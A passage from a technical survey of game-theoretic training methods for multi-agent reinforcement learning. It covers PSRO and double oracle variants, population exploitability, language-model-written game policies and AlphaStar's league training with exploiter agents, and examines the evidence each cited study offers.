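If training produces a network that beats the current mixture, the mixture is exploitable, and more games can confirm this. If training fails, either no better response exists or the learner missed it. Double oracle can stop when its oracle finds no better response, because that oracle never misses one. If PSRO stops under the same rule, its mixture may still be exploitable in the full game.

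Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, worked out what can be concluded when the algorithm stops. They studied generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake data and a classifier tries to distinguish it from real data. This game is zero-sum, and it has a finite but enormous number of strategies because computers store network weights with finite precision. A player's training procedure can produce only some of those strategies, because it may, for example, run out of time or get stuck at a network that no small change to its weights improves.

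Oliehoek and colleagues proved that when the loop stops, neither player can gain by switching to a strategy that its training procedure could have produced. This is the resource-bounded equilibrium from the first section. They also proved an error bound for the full game, similar to the one for XDO. Both bounds are useful only if one knows how close the learner gets to the best response.

Their own training started from random weights, so one failure did not mean that the next attempt would fail too. They discarded unsuccessful responses and ran the loop for a fixed number of rounds. According to the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with equilibrium mixtures eventually converges in a finite game if the oracle has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists.

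That condition doesn't determine when to stop. Suppose an improving response exists and each independent training run has a 1% chance of finding it. The chance that 100 runs all fail would be about 37%, and it would take 299 runs to bring that chance below 5%. In practice nobody knows whether a run's chance of success is 1%, one in a billion or zero, so no number of failed runs can prove that no improving response exists.

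Simulation adds a smaller error. If every game ends in a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of up to about 0.03. This makes a new policy with a true advantage of 0.03 hard to distinguish from one with no advantage. Simulating more games reduces this error but doesn't reveal strategies that training failed to find.

Oliehoek and colleagues tested their finished mixtures by training new attackers of various sizes. Even large attackers gained almost nothing against a mixture from the loop, while small ones could exploit an ordinary generative adversarial network. This is good evidence that the mixtures were harder to beat. But the test can give a negative score, which true NashConv never does, when the attackers do worse than a perfect opponent would. A low score may therefore reflect weak attackers as well as a strong mixture.

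### The cost of the payoff table

With n players and K policies each, the payoff table has K^n entries per player. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, count the games needed to update it. If every entry is an average over m games, the round that brings each player from K − 1 to K policies requires

(K^n − (K − 1)^n) · m

games. With ten policies each and 1,000 games per entry, this is 19,000 games for two players and 3,439,000 for four. Liu and colleagues put the training of one response at about 10,000 games, which would make the table by far the larger expense. The balance is different when training itself takes millions of games or more, as it can in complex games.

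DCH avoids the table by updating its mixtures from the results of individual games as they come in. Its storage grows as n²K² instead of K^n. With two players, both grow as K², so DCH's storage grows more slowly only when there are three or more players.

Simulation-free PSRO also skips the separate evaluation games and uses results from training instead. While a new network trains, the program records its average result against each opponent. These averages form a rough payoff table, which is partly out of date because it includes games from before the network finished learning.

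The method also limits how many policies it keeps, and a limit of 30 worked well in the games tested. When the list is full, each new policy replaces an old one. To choose which one to drop, the program computes an equilibrium of the rough table and sets aside every policy the equilibrium uses. It repeats this with the remaining policies until none are left, then drops the policy with the least weight in the last group. Liu and colleagues chose this rule over dropping the policy with the lowest average because a policy that loses to many others may still be the one that beats a strong opponent.

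The rule can only protect policies that prove useful against known opponents. If the list contains only Rock and Paper, Paper forms the top group and Rock the bottom one. The rule would remove Rock first, although a player needs it once somebody finds Scissors.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Leduc poker and on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid simultaneously for prizes. In Leduc poker it was slightly less exploitable than the best existing PSRO variant they tried, and in two-player Goofspiel it was the least exploitable method. Exploitability took too much computation to calculate for three-player Goofspiel, so they rated the methods by playing them against one another, and theirs rated highest. PSRO took 2.58 times as long as their method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel.

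Choosing the final mixture is harder without an accurate payoff table. Liu and colleagues use the rough table instead and acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem.

### The cost of training every response

Each new network may have to relearn the basics of the game, which slows training. DCH reduces this delay by training all levels in parallel. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues describes another method, NeuPL, which represents every policy with one shared network so that skills learned against one opponent carry over to others.

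PSRO also trains each player's response in separate games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead collect one set of games in which all players follow their current mixtures, then compute every player's response from those games. With two players, this halves the number of training games.

However, the record covers only what the current mixtures do, so if the winning reply starts with a move that no known policy plays, the record contains no information about where that move leads. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game than Leduc poker, the mixtures reach every situation, and the shared record worked almost as well as separate training. In Leduc poker, NashConv stopped improving with the shared record, while PSRO's continued to fall.

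They tried several ways to repair this:

- A cautious version follows the current mixture wherever the record has too few examples. It did better than the basic method but remained well behind PSRO, even when the researchers picked the best threshold in hindsight.
- Random exploration replaces 10% of the recorded moves with random ones. The gain was moderate, and replacing more than 40% made the results worse than with no exploration.
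- Targeted exploration takes half of the moves from the responses currently in training. It came close to PSRO's NashConv with half the training games.
- A hybrid adds an ordinary round of separate training every tenth round. It matched PSRO.

In 100 rounds of training on Leduc poker, with 10,000 games per response, PSRO used 2 million training games, targeted exploration 1 million and the hybrid about 1.1 million. The researchers also ran three games in which simulated particles chase, deceive or push one another. Targeted exploration again performed about as well as PSRO, and both beat two standard multi-agent learning methods. But computing exact best responses was infeasible in these games, so the researchers estimated NashConv using the best of three trained attackers per player. This estimate can make any of the methods look less exploitable than it is.

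Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek also prove a guarantee for the versions with exploration. If R is the range of possible payoffs, δ is the share of exploratory moves and every response is within ε of the best, neither player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by switching strategies when the loop stops. With δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, this bound is at least R. It therefore rules nothing out, because no player can gain more than R anyway. The guarantee also assumes a nearly perfect response, which may not be possible to learn from a fixed record of games.

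### Language models as oracles

A language model can replace reinforcement learning in the search for a response. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each new policy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the current opponents or a description of how they play. The rest of the loop is the same as in PSRO.

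The experiments compared three ways of using the model. It can write a program in one attempt, revise a losing program up to ten times, or supply the changes for an AlphaEvolve search that selects programs by their payoff against the current mixture. The test games were 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors and 100 hands of Leduc poker. The rock-paper-scissors opponents were 43 programs, mostly from past competitions. The poker opponents were a strategy that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and a near-equilibrium strategy from the solver CFR+.

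| Method | Rock-paper-scissors, average | Rock-paper-scissors, worst loss | Leduc, average | Leduc, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Up to ten revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| One attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| CFR+ | not tested | not tested | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The neural networks did worse than chance at rock-paper-scissors, since random throws would break even on average against every opponent. The language model's programs did much better, and information about the opponents was essential. Without it in the prompt, programs written in one attempt still won 135.3 on average but lost 614.2 to their toughest opponent. Contextual regret minimisation, an earlier learning method, beat every program-writing version in the table on both rock-paper-scissors measures, with an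 average of 164.8 and a worst loss of 16.3.

People can also read the programs. The best one for rock-paper-scissors combines 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next throw and gives far more weight to those that have worked recently. The best poker program estimates how likely the opponent is to fold and how likely its own hand is to win, then calculates whether a raise is worthwhile. Against an opponent that always folds, it learns to raise with any hand.

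Each worst loss in the table is the largest loss to any opponent on a short list, so it is only a lower bound on exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that tries to predict its opponent gives up the safety of random throws and can be beaten by an opponent who anticipates its choices. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's training data probably included discussions of rock-paper-scissors strategies, which makes the competition programs a weak test of how it would handle something new.

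Program revision stops as soon as a program breaks even against the current mixture. In a symmetric game, a copy of that mixture would also break even, so the new program may add nothing to the set even when a much better response exists.

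## Choosing which policy to add next

Adding a best response can make the restricted equilibrium more exploitable. For example, in a symmetric game with three policies, suppose B beats A by 0.1, C beats B by 1, and A beats C by 0.1. Double oracle starts with A and adds B, the best response to A. B does better than A against both known policies, so the new restricted equilibrium always plays B. It loses 1 to C, whereas A could lose at most 0.1.

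| Known policies | Restricted equilibrium | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Its exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.1 | A | 0.1 |
| A, B | B | 1 | A 5/6, B 1/6 | 0.083 |
| A, B, C | A 5/6, B 1/12, C 1/12 | 0 | the same | 0 |

In a large game, researchers usually have to stop training long before it reaches an equilibrium. Stopping this run after the second round would leave them with a strategy ten times as exploitable as the first one.

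Going back to A would bring the exploitability down to 0.1 again, but mixing A and B can lower it further. If a player uses B with probability q and A otherwise, an opponent playing B wins 0.1(1 − q) on average and an opponent playing C wins q − 0.1(1 − q). The first amount falls as q rises and the second grows, so exploitability is lowest where they are equal. This happens at q = 1/6, which gives an exploitability of 1/12, or about 0.083.

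### Choosing the mixture against every opponent

Anytime double oracle looks for this mixture in every round. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) set up a separate game for each player, in which that player may mix only its known policies while the opponent may use any policy in the full game. The solution is the player's least exploitable mixture. The algorithm then adds a best response to each player's mixture. If several policies are equally good responses, it chooses one that is not already known. This tie-breaking rule matters in the example because B and C both win 1/12 against the mixture of A and B, but B is already known, so returning it would add nothing.

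Exploitability never rises from one round to the next, because every mixture available in one round is still available in the next. The algorithm also ends at an equilibrium. Let w₁ be the highest payoff the first player can guarantee itself with its known policies, and let w₂ be the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first with its own known policies. Then w₁ ≤ v ≤ w₂, where v is the value of the full game. When no new best responses exist, the unrestricted player's equilibrium strategy in each of the two games uses only known policies. If these two strategies play each other, the first player earns at least w₂ and at most w₁, so all three values must be equal.

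McAleer and colleagues also give an example in which double oracle raises NashConv from 2 to 4 in one round, while the anytime version lowers it to 4/3.

Solving a game in which one side has every possible policy is infeasible for anything large. Anytime PSRO replaces that side with a single neural network in training. The network takes a few learning steps against the current mixture, then the mixture shifts towards the policies that have done well against the network, and the two keep alternating. Liu and colleagues give the rule for the mixture as

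σ_i = exp(η · S_i) / Σ_j exp(η · S_j)

where S_i is policy i's average result over the last 1,000 games it played and η sets how strongly the mixture reacts. At the end of the round, the trained network joins the opponent's list. The number of training games is the same as in PSRO, and the program needs no payoff table. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, developed a similar method that trains several responses in parallel. They report that it ran 50 times faster than existing PSRO methods on Kuhn and Leduc poker and used a tenth of the data, with similar exploitability.

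The guarantee does not extend to learned responses. If the network in the example never discovers C, the mixture drifts towards B, as it does in double oracle, and its exploitability rises to 1. Liu and colleagues point out that the averages S_i also become less reliable as the list grows, because a fixed number of games has to cover more policies. Spreading the same games evenly over 100 policies instead of 10 makes the standard error of each average about three times as large.

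### Population exploitability

The last column of the table measures the list of policies itself, whichever mixture the algorithm happens to choose. For a set of policies Π, the population exploitability is

PE(Π) = min over mixtures σ of policies in Π of e(σ)

When the two players have different lists, researchers average the two values. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, proved that population exploitability never increases when a policy is added, and that it reaches zero only when the known policies can be mixed into an equilibrium. By this measure, double oracle made progress when it added B, because population exploitability fell from 0.1 to 0.083, but the algorithm picked a bad mixture from the improved set.

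However, a good mixture of known policies does not guarantee a good addition. In the bigger-number game from the discussion of double oracle, a player who knows only 0 and 1 can lower its exploitability from 2 to 4/3 by playing 0 two-thirds of the time. If it also knows 2, its best mixture has an exploitability of 10/9. But any mixture without the highest number loses at least 1 to it, so population exploitability stays at 1 or above until the program finds that number. Anytime double oracle still adds the next higher number each time until it gets there.

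### Adding a mixed policy

Some equilibria require many pure strategies. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) describes a large version of rock-paper-scissors in which the equilibrium strategy is to play every action equally often. A method that adds only pure strategies has to add all of them, but adding the even mixture as a single policy would solve the game in one step.

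The ideal policy to add is always an equilibrium strategy, but finding one is the original problem. Self-play PSRO adds a rough approximation instead. In each round, and for each player, three things change together:

- An opponent network learns to beat the player's current mixture.
- A new policy learns to beat the opponent network.
- The mixture, which includes the new policy, shifts towards whatever does well against the opponent network.

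At the end of the round, the program adds the average of all the versions the new policy went through. If the policy spent the round cycling through Rock, Paper and Scissors, its average is a mixture of all three. The new policy learns from games that the opponent network plays anyway, so training it requires extra computation but no extra games. The program also adds an ordinary best response, as anytime PSRO does.

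McAleer and colleagues compared self-play PSRO with PSRO and anytime PSRO. They tested the methods on payoff tables, including a 50-action rock-paper-scissors game and a table of results between StarCraft policies. They also tested them with table-based learners on Leduc poker, a small version of Battleship and four-round rock-paper-scissors, and with deep networks on Liar's Dice, Battleship and the same repeated rock-paper-scissors game. Self-play PSRO lowered exploitability faster in all of these tests, often from the first training round. In repeated rock-paper-scissors with deep networks, the averaged policies had much more weight in the final mixture than the ordinary best responses after five training rounds.

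Self-play PSRO does not always keep its advantage. It tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO, and its exploitability can rise slightly, because a mixture is harder to adjust while one of its policies is still changing. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching to anytime PSRO partway through but have no principled rule for when to switch.

### Looking for different policies

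Another approach is to favour new policies that differ from the known ones. Balduzzi and colleagues argued for this early on, with a broader aim than finding an equilibrium. Adding a move that always forces a draw makes a game's equilibrium trivial, but many other strategies may still be worth knowing against weaker opponents.

They describe a set of policies by its gamescape. Each policy has a row in the payoff table, which lists its results against the known opponents, and the gamescape contains every row that a mixture of known policies can produce. A second copy of Scissors adds nothing to it. They also define a measure called effective diversity:

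d = Σ_i Σ_j p_i · p_j · max(a_ij, 0)

Here p is the restricted equilibrium and a_ij is policy i's payoff against policy j. The measure is high when the policies in the equilibrium beat one another by large margins, and zero when one policy dominates.

The rectified Nash response algorithm tries to increase the diversity of the policy set. It takes each policy with positive probability in the equilibrium and trains it further against only the policies it already beats or draws with. A policy has most to gain against the opponents that beat it, but training against them can reduce diversity. For example, training Rock to do better against Paper makes it more like Scissors, and doing the same for all three makes them more alike.

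Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified Nash response on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide 10 coins over three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and on a smoother variant, differentiable Lotto. The algorithm produced stronger sets of policies than self-play, responses to the equilibrium or responses to a uniform mixture. These comparisons pitted the sets against one another, so they did not measure exploitability. Balduzzi and colleagues also warned that in games where every policy has its own specific weakness, the algorithm could keep producing specialists that each beat only one opponent.

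Rectified Nash response can also stop too early. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others by 2/5. Starting from Rock, the algorithm finds Paper and then Scissors, and the restricted equilibrium plays each a third of the time. The algorithm then trains a response for Rock against an even mix of Rock and Scissors. The best response to that mix is Rock itself, which earns 1/2, while the fourth strategy earns 2/5. The same happens with Paper and Scissors, so the algorithm adds nothing and stops, even though the fourth strategy beats all three. Ordinary double oracle would find the fourth strategy immediately, because it is the best response to the even mixture of all three.

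### Why different results are not enough

Later methods kept the usual best-response objective and added a bonus for diversity. In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021), one part of the bonus is the distance between the new policy's row of payoffs and the nearest point of the gamescape. Another part measures how much the situations and moves that occur when the policy plays differ from those of the existing policies.

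Yao and colleagues proved that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing population exploitability. In their counterexample, the first player has improved versions of Rock, Paper and Scissors, each of which also beats its ordinary version. The second player has only the ordinary three. Suppose the first player knows the top three policies in the table and can add one of the bottom two, and the only known opponents are Rock and Paper.

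| First player's policy | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Improved Rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Improved Paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: improved Scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half Rock, half improved Rock | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |

Improved Scissors gets exactly the same results as ordinary Scissors against the known opponents, so it doesn't enlarge the gamescape, while the half-and-half policy does. Yet only improved Scissors increases what the first player can secure, from 1/5 with its three known policies to 1/3, the value of the full game. Adding the half-and-half policy leaves it at 1/5, because improved Rock does at least as well against every opponent. Improved Scissors looks redundant because it outperforms ordinary Scissors only against Scissors, which is not yet on the opponent's list.

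The measure that Yao and colleagues propose compares how policies act rather than what they earn. Each new policy π maximises

u(π, σ) + λ · min over μ of D(π, μ)

where σ is the opponent's current mixture and μ ranges over all mixtures of the player's known policies. D is the average difference between the two policies' move probabilities, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. Improved Scissors now counts as new because it is not a mixture of the other three.

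This bonus encourages policies that enlarge the set of available mixtures. Enlarging this set never raises population exploitability, whereas enlarging the gamescape can. But it may not lower it either, since the half-and-half policy in the table also lies outside the old set of mixtures and is worthless. To save computation, Yao and colleagues measure D in games against the current opponents, so the bonus misses differences that appear only in situations those opponents never create.

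The method reduced both ordinary and population exploitability more than earlier methods did on Leduc poker and on a table of 888 StarCraft policies. In Goofspiel with eight cards, where calculating exact exploitability would have taken too much computation, its policies won 58% of games against PSRO's and 64% against those of rectified Nash response. The best value of λ varied from game to game, and the paper gives no general way to choose it.

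### Testing candidates before adding them

Global PSRO uses population exploitability to choose which policy to add. Zhang and colleagues motivate this with the worst-case result mentioned earlier, that a rule using only restricted payoffs can be forced to add every strategy in a game. In their proof, they construct the game in response to the rule's choices. Whenever the rule selects a mixture that the existing strategies barely exploit, they add a new strategy that is the best response to it, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every strategy so far. The last strategy therefore beats all the others and is the equilibrium, and the rule reaches it last, if at all. Using the restricted payoffs more cleverly cannot help, because they contain no information about strategies that haven't been added yet.

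Each round of Global PSRO has four steps:

1. Form a pool of mixtures of the known policies. One comes from an ordinary rule, such as the restricted equilibrium, and the rest are random. The experiments on Leduc poker used 16 in total.
2. Train one network that takes a mixture as input and plays a response to it. This gives one candidate policy per mixture.
3. Add each candidate to the list provisionally and estimate the population exploitability of the longer list. The method is that of anytime PSRO, with a second shared network as the unrestricted opponent.
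4. Keep the candidate with the lowest score, along with the second network's response to the best mixture found for that list.

Random mixtures are useful because a unique best response remains the best response to all sufficiently similar mixtures. The space of mixtures therefore divides into regions, and a modest sample may reach many of them. For a version of their worst-case games, Zhang and colleagues prove that with exact responses the expected number of added policies is at most

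2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1))

or N − 1 if that is smaller. N is the number of strategies in the game, S is the number in the equilibrium, K is the size of the pool, and c is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture reveals a given missing equilibrium strategy. With S = 1 and a very large pool, the limit is about four policies. But c depends on the game and may be tiny. If it is one in a million and K is 16, the formula gives about 133,000. In the bigger-number game, where no mixture lets the search skip a number, Global PSRO would add at most two new numbers per round.

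Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of simulated moves for each. The table shows estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel. Where they tried a method with several rules for choosing mixtures, the table shows the version with the lowest final estimate.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
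| NeuPL (one shared network) | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Yao and colleagues' diversity bonus | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| PSRO | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |

Global PSRO also did best on Liar's Dice, Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel. Ordinary PSRO with equilibrium mixtures was slightly better on Kuhn poker, which is so small that the restricted game soon resembles the full one. Much of the gain comes from choosing among candidates, as performance dropped most when the researchers picked a candidate at random or used only the ordinary mixture. Giving candidates a diversity bonus helped noticeably in Leduc poker but little or inconsistently elsewhere.

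The score is the weak point because it is only an estimate. The second network may miss the best reply to a mixture, which makes the list look safer than it is, while a poorly chosen mixture makes it look less safe. The 13-card results in the table are also learned estimates, though they use a larger training budget. Global PSRO's average rises from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million. True population exploitability cannot rise when a list grows, so at least one of those figures must be wrong by 0.014 or more.

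Zhang and colleagues partly correct for weak responses. If a new candidate gets probability p in the best mixture found, its score becomes

PE_new + (1 − p) · (PE_old − u(β, ρ))

where PE_new and PE_old are the estimates with and without the candidate, β is the second network's latest response, and ρ is the best mixture found before the candidate was added. Suppose the old estimate is 0.30, and β earns only 0.20 against both the old and new mixtures. The candidate seems to have improved the list by 0.10, but β is also worse than the earlier response against the old mixture. If p is 0.1, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.29, which removes most of the apparent improvement.

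In the smaller games, choosing candidates by their exact population exploitability improved the results only modestly, so the estimates were already useful there. But the correction can only compare learned responses with each other. If training never finds C in the three-policy example, the estimate and the corrected score for {A, B} are both zero, and the recommended mixture is B alone, which loses 1 to C.

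## League training with exploiter agents

League training puts more effort into finding strong responses by training some agents only to find weaknesses in other agents, while others learn to be strong in general. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used it to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. In the game, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings. An agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of steps per game, so computing an exact best response is infeasible.

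DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help someone practise. Such a friend keeps playing whatever exposes the learner's flaws, rather than trying to beat every possible opponent.

### Three kinds of agent

Every agent starts as a copy of a network trained to imitate humans in 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then improves the agent. From time to time, the program saves a frozen copy of each agent and adds it to the league. Vinyals and colleagues call these frozen copies players.

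| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten main players and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, and sometimes their past copies | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
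| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

The main agents are the ones the researchers want to use. A forgotten player is an old copy of a main agent that the current one can no longer beat. The main agent spends 15% of its games playing forgotten players and strong exploiters, or on self-play if there are none.

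A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, and its strategy may fail against other opponents. Once a copy of it joins the league, the main agents keep playing against that strategy and can learn to counter it, while the exploiter restarts training and may find a different weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

The time limits are short. Each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 4 billion steps took about 22 hours. An exploiter that has found no weakness by its time limit still joins the league.

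### Choosing opponents by win rate

The uniform sampling of fictitious self-play wastes many games on opponents that the learner nearly always beats. AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play instead. If A is the learner, it meets the frozen player B with probability

P(opponent is B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where the sum covers all the candidate opponents. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that often beat the learner, and more strongly so for larger p. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. Suppose there are three opponents, which the learner beats in 90%, 50% and 10% of games:

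| Learner's win rate | Uniform | 1 − x | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

The difference matters more in a large league. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 players but only 5% against one exploiter. Its average win rate is still 94%, and under uniform sampling it meets the exploiter in only one game out of 100, so training puts little pressure on it to fix the weakness. With (1 − x)² weighting, it meets the exploiter in 78% of its games. Vinyals and colleagues therefore describe this weighting as a rough way of improving the agent's worst result instead of its average.

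The weights depend on the learner's own results, so they change as it improves. An opponent that the learner always beats drops out of training, but returns if the learner starts losing to it again. In double oracle, the weights would instead be an equilibrium of the restricted game.

Facing only the hardest opponents can also waste games, because a learner that always loses learns little about how to improve. AlphaStar therefore uses the weighting x(1 − x) for main exploiters and struggling main agents. A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents can practise on their older copies. In self-play, the open-source code in DI-engine's *starcraft player* similarly uses the same weighting to pick a past copy of the current opponent if that opponent is too strong.

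### How much the exploiters helped

The full league trained 12 agents at once, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. Training took 44 days, with 32 of Google's TPU chips per agent, and produced almost 900 players. The final main agents then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. They reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with all three races and were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

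To find out how much each part of the method contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss on both sides:

| League | Main agents' test Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| League exploiters also added | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo rating summarises results against a fixed set of test agents. On the paper's scale, a 284-point gain means the full league's main agents should win roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of their games against main agents trained without exploiters. However, at least 20 of the 57 test agents were exploiters from AlphaStar's own league, so agents trained with exploiters had already practised against similar opponents.

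Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. Imagine a game in which one side picks an agent from league A, the other picks one from league B, and the two agents play each other. If P_ij is the probability that agent i from A beats agent j from B, and p and q are the two sides' equilibrium mixtures, then

RPP(A, B) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i · P_ij · q_j

Relative population performance compares two leagues, and evenly matched leagues score 50%. If league A contains Rock, Paper and Scissors, league B contains only Rock and Paper, and a draw counts as half a win, A scores 67%. But two leagues like B score 50% against each other, even though anyone who finds Scissors can exploit both. According to the caption of the published chart, relative population performance measures exploitability, but it covers only strategies that at least one of the two leagues has found. The scores also depend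 on the opposing league, which neither the caption nor the paper's definition names.

These experiments were also short, running for 10 billion steps, or a little over two days at 50,000 steps per second. They show that exploiters help early in training, when an exploiter that restarts from the imitation network is not far behind the main agent. They provide much less evidence about the later weeks of training.

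Another set of experiments, without exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents:

| Opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Past players, chosen uniformly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, chosen by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half past players chosen by win rate | 1,540 | 71% |

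Self-play produced a strong agent that lost more than half of its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Adding past players as training opponents largely prevented this without reducing Elo.

### Evidence that the main agents were robust

During the full run, Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 validation agents outside the league, each trained to follow a hand-picked strategy, such as attacking early with flying units. The main agents won more than 80 of 160 games against a growing share of the validation agents. The chart's caption reverses the two sides, but the axis label and the main text both show that the main agents improved.

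The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a further sign that the main agents were becoming robust, but the exploiters may just have had too little training to keep up. The main agents trained for about 190 billion steps without a reset, while each main exploiter was reset after at most 4 billion. The exploiters' success would probably have fallen even if the main agents had kept all their weaknesses and only become better at ordinary play.

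Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, so the main agents were not cycling through the same strategies. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which explains part of the difference. But if a quarter of the players were main agents, groups with at least one exploiter would outnumber groups of only main agents by just 63 to 1, whereas the ratio for cycles is about 15,000 to 1. StarCraft therefore has many cycles, and comparing each main agent only with its predecessors would miss nearly all of them.

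The online matches also do not show how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play, which Vinyals and colleagues state they do not directly measure. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study its games and prepare for it, and the final version played only 30 games with each race. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player who had faced an earlier version, told DeepMind that he could still see weaknesses in the final one.

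Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found in the published recordings of the online games that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One of these was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds cannons near the opponent's base at the start of the game. The AlphaStar team had tested AlphaStar against a version of the cannon rush, which was among the strategies they chose for their validation agents, but humans could still win with it.

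### Strategies that exploiters cannot reach

AlphaStar depended heavily on human games. Without human data, its test Elo was 149. Starting from a network trained to imitate human play raised it to 1,020, and penalising the agent for straying too far from human play raised it to 1,400. Having agents follow build orders and other strategic choices from human games brought it to 1,540.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why learning from scratch is hard. If an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units tries air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct decisions that would make air units worthwhile.

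The exploiters face the same difficulty. They start from human play, are penalized for departing from it, and have a limited number of steps before they enter the league. They may therefore never find a winning strategy that no human uses or that takes longer to learn. Repeating the search is of limited help because every main exploiter restarts from the same imitation network. If that network is a bad starting point for finding a particular weakness, repeated attempts may all fail for the same reason.

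Agents can miss even a single move in a much simpler game. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained agents on Footsies, a fighting game in which two characters try to land a special attack. For one version of this attack, the player must hold the attack button for 15 consecutive steps and then release it while pressing a direction. Random play does this about 0.001% of the time. Agents trained with four methods almost never learned to use the move, except that one method's agents used it briefly and then stopped. McDonald and colleagues suggest that techniques that keep play random, which work well in small test games, may make such a move even harder to learn.

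### When exploiters fall behind

The exploiters' time limit became a serious problem when Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to repeat the method with less computing power in *TStarBot-X*. They first copied AlphaStar's league for Zerg against Zerg, generating training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several runs, the main agent settled on one of two simple early attacks within a few days.

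Giving each exploiter as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt, and very few players would have joined the league. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, especially as it improved. Han and colleagues concluded from AlphaStar's published results that its main exploiters could rarely keep up late in training either. They suggest that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere.

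They introduced three new types of exploiter:

- A specific exploiter starts from one of six networks, each trained further on human games with a particular unit or strategy. This gives the search several starting points.
- An evolutionary exploiter continues from the past exploiter of its type that does best against the main agent.
- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues from a past exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If several qualify, it chooses the one closest to 50%, and if none do, it restarts from its imitation network.

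Continuing training from earlier exploiters saves time but narrows the search. Han and colleagues found that evolutionary exploiters with short training periods could fill the league with strong, similar strategies, which abruptly changed the main agent's estimated chances of winning. The adaptive version explores more strategies because it continues only from exploiters that no later exploiter has built on.

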